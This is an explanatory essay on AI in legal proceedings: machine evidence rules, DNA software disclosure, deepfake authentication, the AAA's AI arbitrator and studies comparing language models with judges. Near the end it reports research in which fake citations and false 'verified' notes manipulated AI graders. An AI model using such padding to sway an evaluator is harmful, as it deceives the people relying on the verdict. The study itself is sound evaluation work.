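The most promising result comes from a machine that shows its evidence. Los Angeles' main trial court reviews up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which creditors seek when the person they sued has not responded. Only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond, so hardly anyone contests the creditor's papers. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and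 found that the court should have denied judgment in 4% and awarded less in 10%.

The team built an assistant that checks the creditor's documents against each legal requirement, recommends an answer and links it to the relevant passage or table in the file. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Students who had it were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. Students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone on most requirements. They caught most of its mistakes, though it sometimes led them to accept an error that students without it avoided.

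The assistant probably worked because a student could open the cited page and check the date in seconds. A fraud-risk score or a detector's percentage has no cited page to check. The assistant also helped the absent defendant by testing the accuser's evidence, whereas Michigan's MiDAS treated the silence of the accused as proof.

Only 11 test cases had a defect serious enough to block judgment, so the rise in the share that students rejected, from 73% to 82%, amounts to one case. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and court staff under more pressure might rely more on the recommendations. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but reviewers who rarely find mistakes may stop opening the cited pages.

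## AI-generated evidence in court: who must show it is reliable

A court can require proof that a machine is reliable before a jury hears its result, instead of relying on someone to notice a mistake afterwards. In American federal courts, a party that calls an expert must first persuade the judge that the expert's methods are sound. No rule clearly requires the same when a party offers a program's conclusion without an expert. The committee responsible for the federal evidence rules has worked on such a rule for over three years but has not yet adopted one.

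### Why a machine resembles a witness

Courts distrust second-hand statements because the speaker may have lied, forgotten, misperceived or expressed himself badly. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who wants software independently tested before courts rely on it, argued that a machine can mislead a jury in comparable ways, although it has no motive to lie. Errors can come from its design (a programmer's wrong assumption or a bug), its input (bad data) or its operation (careless use or a worn part). New Jersey's breath tests had a design error in the handling of a third breath and an operating error when a coordinator skipped the thermometer check.

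Unlike a human witness, a program doesn't take an oath, answer questions in front of the jury, or have to explain earlier statements that contradict its testimony. Most American courts also hold that the hearsay rule doesn't apply to its output. Instead of cross-examination, Roth proposed safeguards suited to machines, such as access to the software before trial and disclosure of a machine's other results on the same evidence, much as the defence can obtain a witness's earlier statements.

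### How software reads a DNA mixture

Software that interprets mixed DNA shows why design matters. American laboratories compare people's DNA at 20 standard places in the genome. At each place a person has two variants, one from each parent, which laboratories label with numbers. A clean sample from one person is easy to read, but a sample from a gun that three people have handled may contain up to six variants at a single place. Some of these may be too faint to detect, a problem analysts call dropout.

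Specialised programs deal with this by calculating a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of these DNA results if the suspect contributed / probability of them if a stranger did

A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the prosecution, and a ratio below 1 supports the defence. The ratio is not the probability that the suspect is guilty, or even that the DNA is his, because those probabilities also depend on the other evidence.

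The simplest case is a faint DNA trace from one person that shows only variant 16 at one place, when the suspect has 16 and 17. Either the trace isn't his, or his 17 dropped out, meaning it failed to register. Let *d* be the chance that any one variant drops out, and suppose that 20% of the variants in the population at this place are 16. If the trace is the suspect's, the probability of this result is *d*(1 − *d*). A stranger could produce the same result by having two copies of 16, which has probability 0.04 if we assume that two copies always register, or by having one copy of 16 and a different variant that dropped out, which has probability 0.32 × *d*(1 − *d*).

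| Assumed chance of dropout | Ratio at one place | Ratio if five places show the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.42 | about 1 to 73, against the suspect being the source |
| 40% | 2.05 | about 37 to 1, in favour |

Both rows use the same laboratory data, but the assumption about dropout determines which side the data support. Real programs estimate dropout from signal strength instead of using one fixed figure, but they do so with a model their developers chose.

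Two respected programs can disagree about the same DNA evidence. When New York prosecuted Oral Hillary for the murder of a 12-year-old boy, the program STRmix linked him to DNA from under the boy's fingernail, while its rival TrueAllele found no statistical support for the link. The judge excluded the STRmix result in 2016, largely because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and Hillary was acquitted.

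### Pickett and 170,000 lines of code

In 2017 two men fired into a group of people in Jersey City, killing a man and wounding a girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and found guns and a ski mask nearby. The state's laboratory could not interpret the DNA on them by ordinary methods, so the samples went to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software connected Pickett to the items.

Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code to challenge whether the program was reliable enough to use at trial. Cybergenetics offered to let a reviewer see it, but the reviewer could take only handwritten notes and would owe $1 million if any secret got out. The program had about 170,000 lines, and the company's founder estimated that a careful reader would get through ten an hour. At that rate, reading it all would take eight and a half years of full-time work. The founder meant this to show that reading the code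 was pointless, but it is also a good reason to let an expert load the code onto a computer and test it.

The trial judge refused the request, but New Jersey's appeal court reversed in *State v. Pickett* (2021) and ordered disclosure under a protective order to guard the company's secrets. The prosecution had to prove that the program's method was scientifically accepted, and the court did not think a judge could decide this properly if only the developer's side had examined the software. The court told judges in such cases to consider whether an expert had given a rational basis for the request, how specific the request was, and whether a protective order could protect the owner.

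Cybergenetics had a serious argument that TrueAllele was reliable. Dozens of validation studies had tested it on mixtures whose contributors the researchers knew, and a program that keeps getting such mixtures right is probably sound. But the studies mostly involved the company or crime laboratories, and a test supports only results from similar samples. President Obama's science advisers concluded in 2016 that the evidence for such programs covered mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA, so a result from a fainter trace needs further support.

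In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered New York City's laboratory to disclose the code of its own DNA program. A defence expert who read the code found that the program discarded some data under certain conditions, a step the published description of the method had not mentioned. The laboratory said this made no real difference to its results. Caproni later joined the committee that drafted the federal rule on machine evidence.

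In New Jersey, Pickett's lawyers did not have to show that TrueAllele contained an error before they could look for one, whereas Minnesota's drivers had to show that the breath-test code would help their defence. Both rules exclude speculative requests, but New Jersey requires only reasons that an outside expert can give.

### Rule 702 and the witness who pressed the button

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

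- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the expert has applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

An expert who relies on DNA software has to show that the software meets these requirements too. Problems arise when no expert testifies. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Furman, the federal judge in New York who chairs the committee, gives the example of a witness who reports a facial recognition match but only "pressed the button". Under another rule, a party can use a certificate to show that output came from a particular computer, but the certificate doesn't show that the output is correct. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule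 squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The party offering the output would bear the burden, so a prosecutor with a facial recognition match would have to show that the program works on images like the one in the case, rather than leaving the defendant to show that it fails. English courts, by contrast, presume that computers work.

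The published draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", so that parties would not need an expert to show that a thermometer was reliable. The phrase is clear in extreme cases, but lawyers would probably have argued for years about whether it covered devices such as breath analysers.

The rule would also bind individuals who offer a machine's result in their own favour. If a student sued in federal court and relied on a free detector's finding that her essay was human-written, she would have to prove that the detector was reliable. It would apply only in court, so a university panel or benefits agency could keep using scores as it does now.

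### Objections to Rule 707

Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department thought the draft rule unnecessary because, in its view, Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and the draft addressed speculative future needs. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). But Rule 702 governs testimony by qualified witnesses, so a judge has to stretch it to cover output presented without one. Some judges would do so, but a defendant's protection shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case.

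It is less clear whether the problem exists yet. A witness at the January 2026 hearings reported finding no attempt in the case law to offer generative AI conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee this was already happening with AI evidence, especially in criminal cases. Reported cases are a poor guide because most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and a defendant who pleads guilty after seeing a facial recognition match leaves no ruling on it.

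Business groups worried that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free enterprise, supported the aim but argued that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable machine evidence because it described how to get such evidence admitted without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this". She is right about the law, but a rule can still draw lawyers' attention to a route few had noticed.

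In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which speaks for corporate defendants, asked how the other side can test AI output at trial with no expert to cross-examine, even if a judge finds the output reliable enough to admit. Some commenters wanted the rule to require an expert every time, which would protect criminal defendants best. The opposing argument is that good validation tests may prove more than an expert hired by the party, and that a program may one day be able to demonstrate its own accuracy.

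Claimants have more to fear from the cost of showing that evidence is reliable. Someone injured in a crash may rely on data from her car, which the term "machine-generated" could cover as easily as a facial recognition match. If she had to hire an expert to vouch for the data, a modest claim might not be worth bringing. Most commenters agreed that the term was too broad. The American College of Trial Lawyers, whose members come from both sides of the courtroom, nevertheless endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

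### The redraft and the delay

The committee published the draft in August 2025. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agenda, 2026). On 7 May 2026 it declined to send the rule forward and rewrote it.

The rewritten draft meets several of the objections. It requires advance notice and "ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert", allowing other proof only in exceptional circumstances. Under the draft note, judges should ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether tests resembled the case at hand, and whether the opponent has received enough information about how the system works. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result, unless an expert can show how the developer trained the system and that tests found a low error rate.

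The new draft is also narrower because it replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. DNA software probably fits this definition, but an accounting system that loses transactions, such as Horizon, probably doesn't, even though Horizon did more proven harm than any AI system in this field. Roth had suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions", which would include both.

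Furman's committee reported these decisions to its parent body, the Standing Committee, which met on 3 and 4 June. The Standing Committee's chair had suggested hearing from technology experts before a second round of public comment, and the evidence committee heard from them at its Boston meeting on 15 October. No rule has followed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the earliest date for any version more than three years away.

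Bellin would instead apply the hearsay rule. That would deal with the officer who quotes ChatGPT, because the officer could not repeat a chatbot's accusation any more than a neighbour's. The committee had thought the rule a poor fit, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and a program cannot be cross-examined.

### Deepfakes: the challenger goes first

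Rule 707 deals with evidence that everyone knows a machine produced, whereas a deepfake is a fabricated recording or image that someone offers as real. The usual test for genuineness, Rule 901, is easy to pass because the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. One witness who recognises the voice is usually enough.

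A working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would add a second test for suspected fakes, with the burdens in a different order from those in Rule 707.

| | AI output offered as AI output (draft Rule 707) | Recording that may be a deepfake (draft Rule 901(c)) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first | The party offering it | The party challenging it |
| What that party must show | Reliability, as more likely than not | Enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication |
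| What happens next | The judge admits or excludes it | The party offering it must show that it is more likely than not authentic |

The first step is a burden of production, which a party would not meet just by calling the recording a fake. Otherwise every party with a genuine video could face the expense of proving that nobody had altered it. Guilty people would also have an incentive to make the accusation, a problem scholars call the liar's dividend. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

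If the challenger passes the first step, the second is demanding. The draft note warns that a witness who recognises the recording will not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake can fool the witness too. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a computer scientist and lawyer, proposed a different second step, which would admit the item only if its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect (quoted in NAPCO's *The End of Reality*, 2025). A recording that the judge thinks is 45% likely to be genuine stays out under the committee's draft, but the judge could still admit it under Grimm and Grossman's version if it mattered enough to the case.

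The committee is holding its draft in reserve because it has seen few disputes over deepfakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a January 2026 survey had dealt with a claim that a recording or photograph was a deepfake. The survey does not measure how many fakes went unquestioned. At the Boston meeting, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not believe science would ever provide a way to detect AI images. If she is right, the traditional safeguard of letting jurors look at an image and decide whether it is real will weaken. The evidence rules have the same problem, according to the abstract of Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's *The Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026), because they assume that people can tell real media from synthetic media, or at least know when they can't.

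### A twitching witness in California

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in a California state court, shows how the two steps might work. The claimants, who had no lawyer, submitted videos of people supporting their case. In one, Exhibit 6C, the witness spoke in a monotone, her face was fuzzy, and she kept repeating the same twitches, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*. Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded that the video was a deepfake and threw out the case in September 2025.

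If the draft rule had been in force and the defendant had objected, its lawyers could have pointed to the voice, the face, the looping movements, and any mismatch between the file's metadata and the claimants' account of how they recorded it. That would probably have been enough for a reasonable person to find that the video was fabricated. The claimants would then have had to show that the video was more likely than not real. The obvious way would have been to bring the witness to court, or to produce the original file and the phone that recorded it. If they could do neither, the judge would have excluded the video. But the rule would apply only when a party objected, and in this case the judge noticed the problem herself.

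Fabricated evidence is much harder to challenge when it is convincing and the other side has the file. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a person was indicted based on it. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court when the informant was sentenced for obstruction. Nobody has shown that AI made the material, so the draft rule might not have covered it.

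The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed eight kinds of evidence that could support a challenge. They include odd timestamps, missing metadata, gaps in the record of who held the file, and the lack of an original. Brinsa points out that a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the recording. The defendant in Texas knew that the events had not happened, but the informant or the government held nearly everything else that might have proved it. Sub-postmasters were in the same position when they needed Horizon's error log to justify asking for it. The draft requires the challenger to give notice but does not require the other side to hand over the original file. Treating a missing original as a ground for suspicion helps a little, since a party that withholds the original strengthens the challenge.

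Wilbur (2026) reported in November, in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee was about to release rules covering both AI evidence and deepfakes.

### When the maker withholds the evidence

The European Union has gone further and penalizes secrecy. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive, lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date.

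The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose an insulin pump gives a patient an overdose. If she makes her claim plausible with hospital records and evidence that she entered her usual dose, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the pump's logs and test results, while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the pump was defective. The same presumption applies if the patient shows that the pump did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury.

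Even when the manufacturer hands over everything, the software may be too complex for the patient to prove her case. If that makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect, and it can presume the causal link on the same basis. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The patient must make her claim plausible before any of this begins, and the manufacturer has the logs, which counters the possible objection that manufacturers will have to defend good products against weak claims.

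A rule like this would have helped the sub-postmasters, but the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as a false benefits debt or an undeserved fine, and it doesn't apply when a court is deciding whether a defendant is guilty. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion directive that would have brought similar disclosure orders and presumptions to claims that someone's fault in developing or using an AI system had caused harm. In 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

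## AI judges and arbitrators: challenging a decision a machine made

A speed camera or an AI-text detector supplies one piece of evidence, and a person decides what it proves. An AI judge or arbitrator (a private judge the parties use instead of a court) weighs the evidence from both sides and proposes who should win. The losing party then has to find a fault in a whole decision, usually on appeal, rather than dispute one doubtful figure.

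### What the losing party has to show

The claimant has to prove the case at trial, but on appeal the burden falls on whoever lost. American federal appeals courts decide questions of law for themselves but overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous". Suppose a builder claims $20,000 for extra work, and the trial judge finds that the homeowner approved it in an ambiguous email. Appeal judges will usually leave that finding alone even if they think the email probably meant something else.

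The usual reason for this deference is that the trial judge saw the witnesses. That reason disappears if a program decided the case from documents, because the appeal judges can read the same documents. But in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) the U.S. Supreme Court gave two other reasons. Trial judges become good at finding facts through long practice, and a party who has spent heavily on persuading one judge should not have to persuade three more. The argument about expense also applies to a program's decision, but the argument about skill would need test results showing that the program is good at finding facts.

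Arbitration awards are even harder to challenge. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, evident bias, a refusal to hear important evidence, or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties gave. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is normally not enough. If an AI system misreads a contract and the human arbitrator adopts the misreading, the losing party probably won't be able to overturn the award.

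### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private arbitrations, launched an "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025. It first handled two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. The AAA now offers it for commercial disputes too.

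The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, and its website set out the process:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fee and the human arbitrator's pay. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration, provided the parties had agreed to use the AAA, and the claimant gets the money back.
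2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else.
3. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them.
4. The AI analyses the key issues and drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. A human arbitrator, whom the AI selects from the AAA's roster, approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

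The third step is a safeguard that most courts lack. It lets a builder see before the decision that the system has confused two invoices, whereas a litigant in court often doesn't learn what the judge misunderstood until the judgment.

The rest of the process is harder to see. Parties who choose this process "consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision", but the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) *AI Arbitrator* page says that a human always decides the outcome. Both statements can be true, but how much the human arbitrator contributes depends on what he does with the draft, and the parties never see the draft or the analysis of the key issues. They also agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness. A party can ask for case documents, but the AAA decides which ones are confidential. A losing party who suspects that the arbitrator signed the draft after a quick look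 has almost no way to prove it. The suspicion is reasonable, since teachers in the Greek grading experiment left much of an obvious error in place when they reviewed a grade someone else had given.

After the award, a party has ten business days to ask for corrections, and the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

These terms seem acceptable for two companies arguing over a drainage contract. Both have to opt in, and a contract that only names the AAA does not count as opting in. They can also choose at the start to make the award advisory. The same terms would be much harder to defend if an employer or a phone company could impose them in its standard contract.

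The human signature also has a legal purpose. Schmitz, a legal scholar quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, questions whether American courts could enforce an award that no human had signed off on.

### Estonia's "robot judge"

Many accounts of AI judging begin with Estonia, which was wrongly reported to be designing a "robot judge" for small claims. The magazine Wired published the story in March 2019, and others repeated it, including the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the story misleading and said that the public sector had never had such a project or even the ambition.

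Estonia does have an automated way to collect undisputed debts. A creditor files a claim of up to €8,000 online, and software generates a payment order from it. Staff at one county court check that the court has jurisdiction and that the papers reach the debtor. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026), the order has the force of a judgment, and the official description does not expressly tell the parties that a computer largely produced it. Luha, in *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025*, counts 31,120 payment-order matters that year, against 37,538 ordinary civil ones.

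The software receives no evidence, so it doesn't judge anything. Unless the debtor raises a substantial objection, the creditor wins without the proof a trial would require.

Estonia's courts eventually decided that this was unacceptable for payday loans and stopped processing expedited payment orders for them. A court has to check that a consumer lender lent responsibly, which it can't do in a procedure without evidence. Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of the district court in Tallinn, said in ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* that "we're just creating more debtors". The change may be part of the reason the total number of payment-order matters fell by 34% in 2025.

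Estonian courts now use AI to examine filings before they reach a judge. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a presentation by Lauri, an adviser on the courts, lists checks on whether lenders met their duties and requests for missing information in child support cases. The planned next step is for AI to write first drafts of judgments. If that happens, Estonian judges will be in much the same position as AAA arbitrators, though the losing party will have an ordinary right of appeal.

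### Federal judges and GPT on the same cases

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), first circulated in January 2025, compares a language model with judges by giving it a case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In the case, a trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes committed by an army he supported. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

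The experiment had four versions. Participants received a precedent that supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. They also read about a defendant who had either worked for reconciliation after the war or mocked the tribunal. His character had no legal bearing on the appeal.

The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent little weight. OpenAI's GPT-4o, run 25 times on each version, mostly followed the precedent and gave little weight to sympathy for the defendant. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only 40% of the judges did. Law students in another experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did.

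In Posner and Saran's study, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs even when the precedent supported overturning it, and the judges upheld it slightly more often. They suspected that the model had picked up a bias towards affirming, since most appeals fail. When they asked it instead to say, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right, it disagreed with the court much more often where the precedent called for that. Telling the model to act as an appeal judge therefore seems to have added to the law's existing presumption in favour of the first decision.

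Judges rarely handle war crimes, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with a car accident. An injured passenger had suffered $750,000 in damages for pain and disfigurement. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, and the judge had to decide which law applied. Judges in Wyoming had to use the law of the state where the accident happened, while judges in South Dakota had to use the law of the state most closely connected with the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived. Sixty-one federal judges had already decided versions of this case, and Posner and Saran had GPT-5 and other models do the same.

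| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 made no errors in 200 runs, and rewording the prompt did not change the result. Models have improved a good deal since, so the claim that they apply clear rules poorly is no longer a good objection to AI judges.

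The judges' departures from the law may not have been mistakes. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%, and Posner and Saran suspect that many of them thought it unjust to limit a disfigured woman's compensation. South Dakota's standard may have allowed that, because it lists several factors, but Wyoming's rule did not. Without the cap, the driver would have had to pay about half of the $750,000 himself, and he could fairly object to losing it because a judge disliked it. Posner and Saran lean towards the judges, partly because nobody thinks law students would make better ones. That inference seems weak, because students may be worse judges simply for lack of experience with witnesses, settlements and difficult lawyers, which none of these experiments tested.

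Sentencing gives judges much more discretion. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. The study treats closeness to that average as accuracy. This favours the models, because a program that had learned to imitate typical sentences would score well even if those sentences were too harsh.

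### The same dispute, another answer

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested then-leading models on 500 questions from real cases about which of two parties should win. Each model was asked the identical question several times, on the settings that should make answers most repeatable, and the models sometimes changed the winner.

GPT-5's 200 consistent decisions suggest that models have become more consistent where the law gives a definite answer. Wording still matters in less definite tasks. *JudgeSense* (2026) had 25 models grade other models' answers, and sent each request in two wordings with the same meaning. Agreement fell on all four kinds of task, by more than the models' ordinary inconsistency could explain. Grading an answer is different from deciding a case, but a tribunal also has to choose how to word its question to the model,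 and the losing party won't know whether another wording would have changed the decision.

The choice of model may matter more. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which two models acted as jurors in the same 99 disputes. ChatGPT 5.5 found for the consumer in three and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, so they disagreed in at least 11. Opus 4.7's total was closer to that of human jurors. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, disagreed with Opus 4.7 in exactly 11 cases. A company that could pick the model in its standard contract would have a reason to pick ChatGPT 5.5, and an update could unintentionally change the result for a customer.

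### Cheap hearings for people who get none

The best argument for AI adjudication is that many people now get no real hearing. Hardly anyone contests a small fine, and court attorneys in Los Angeles process unanswered debt claims in minutes. A program could read each file in full.

The AAA's service does not yet reach these people. The AAA estimates that it cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%, but the $2,500 fee is still far more than most fines and many benefits debts. Part of that fee pays the human arbitrator. Removing the arbitrator would make the service much cheaper, but it would also remove the check on the draft and might make the award unenforceable.

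Posner and Saran suggest a compromise: AI decides low-stakes disputes that depend on mechanical rules, and human judges can review the results. This makes sense for a question like the Wyoming one. But if review happens only when the loser requests it, the plan relies on the same people who did not answer the creditor's claim to make that request. A court could instead review a random sample of decisions and publish how many it changes. It could also use the AI mainly to test the accuser's papers, as Estonia is starting to do with lenders, so that a defendant who says nothing doesn't lose automatically.

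### One mistake in every case

Supporters also argue that AI judges would treat like cases alike, but this means a model can repeat the same mistake in every similar case. GPT-4.1 scored 50% in the accident case because it got every South Dakota decision right and every Wyoming decision wrong. It applied the law of the state where the two people lived, whatever rule the court had to follow. Every Wyoming litigant hurt by that mistake would have lost, and appealing to the same model would not have helped them.

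If two human judges each decide 5% of cases wrongly and their errors are independent, then when one rehears the other's cases from the beginning, both will get the decision wrong in 1 of 400 cases. If one AI model with the same error rate hears each case twice and repeats its errors, both decisions will be wrong in 1 of 20. Real judges share some errors too, so the gap is smaller in practice, but an appeal is more useful when the second decision-maker can make different mistakes.

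One correction can fix an error that AI judges share, whereas an appeal court has to correct human judges one at a time, but somebody has to notice the pattern first. When a court publishes its decisions, lawyers and researchers have a chance to spot it. Arbitration decisions usually aren't published, and the AAA's rules keep cases confidential, so each losing party would see one odd result and have no reason to suspect that many others had received the same one.

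In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the related hope that judges could use a language model to determine objectively what ordinary people understand a legal text to mean. Someone still has to choose the model and phrase the question, and the 99 consumer disputes show how much the choice of model can matter.

### Reasons that may not explain the result

The losing party challenges a judgment by attacking its reasons, so the stated reasons need to be the ones that produced it. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the war crimes appeal as a legal realist, a judge who considers practical and moral consequences as well as rules. It reached the same result as before but justified it differently, citing "the realities of modern conflict". An appeal that refuted the new justification might therefore not have addressed what caused the decision.

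Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Law students rated its reasoning on 22 of them. A prompt that set out the court's method step by step raised the rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but agreement with the court fell from 18 cases to 17. A program that always answered "violation" would also have agreed with it in 17. Most of the model's reasoning was also hidden, because OpenAI charges for the internal reasoning but does not release it, and the summaries it provides instead were often blank.

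Judges also conceal what influences their decisions, perhaps more effectively. Sympathy seems to have influenced the federal judges in the war crimes case, but none of them mentioned it. Three of the 31 wrote reasons that contradicted their own decision, which GPT-4o never did in 100 runs. If written reasons are an unreliable guide to both kinds of decision, AI decisions are at least easier to test, because anyone with access to the model can rerun a case a hundred times in an afternoon with only the defendant's name changed, which is impossible with a judge.

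A losing party could therefore be given a right to rerun the decision, which would be better than a right to reasons. She could change one thing that should not matter, such as her nationality or the order of the documents, and see whether she still loses. She would need the exact model version, the tribunal's instructions to it, and the settings. For similar reasons, New Jersey's courts made the breath-test machine print its software version on every result. The AAA's rules do not guarantee the parties any of this. However, a rerun cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, so a party harmed by one would still have to argue from the documents.

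### Nobody to hold responsible

Under the AAA's rules, the parties agree that neither the association nor the human arbitrator is liable for anything they do or fail to do in the case. Judges are also generally immune from lawsuits over their decisions, as are most arbitrators, because otherwise losing parties would sue them.

Judges are also accountable because they work in public, they sign their reasons, and voters or elected politicians have some say in choosing them. Posner and Saran doubt that people would accept a machine judge they could not influence through appointments. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner told an audience in April 2026 that AI was unlikely to replace human judges soon.

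A public body could be accountable for an AI judge if it chose the model openly, tested it before use and withdrew it when it failed. This accountability might be stricter than what most judges face. It would require a new law, since no court currently offers litigants the test results of software that helped draft a judgment.

### AI-generated evidence before an AI judge

Suppose a university sends a disputed essay to an AI tribunal with a detector's report that rates it 98% AI-written. The student then has to show that the score is wrong and that the tribunal gave it too much weight. Like a lecturer, the tribunal may also count the same evidence twice, by treating the phrasing that triggered the detector as a separate sign of AI use.

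A report can also look more authoritative than it is. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), another study of models that grade answers, added fake citations to answers without changing their content. Verdicts changed in about 30% of cases for every text-generating model tested, including Anthropic's Opus with extended reasoning. When the study put flawed reasoning into the better of two answers, Opus detected it in 93% of cases. Models are evidently much better at detecting bad arguments than at ignoring citations they have not checked. A note to the grader that falsely described a wrong answer as verified also misled some models.

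A party who submits a polished machine-written report could therefore gain an advantage without lying about the facts. The AAA limits its AI to what the parties submit, which keeps out material nobody has seen but leaves the opponent to find any invented references. An individual without a lawyer will struggle to do that in ten business days.

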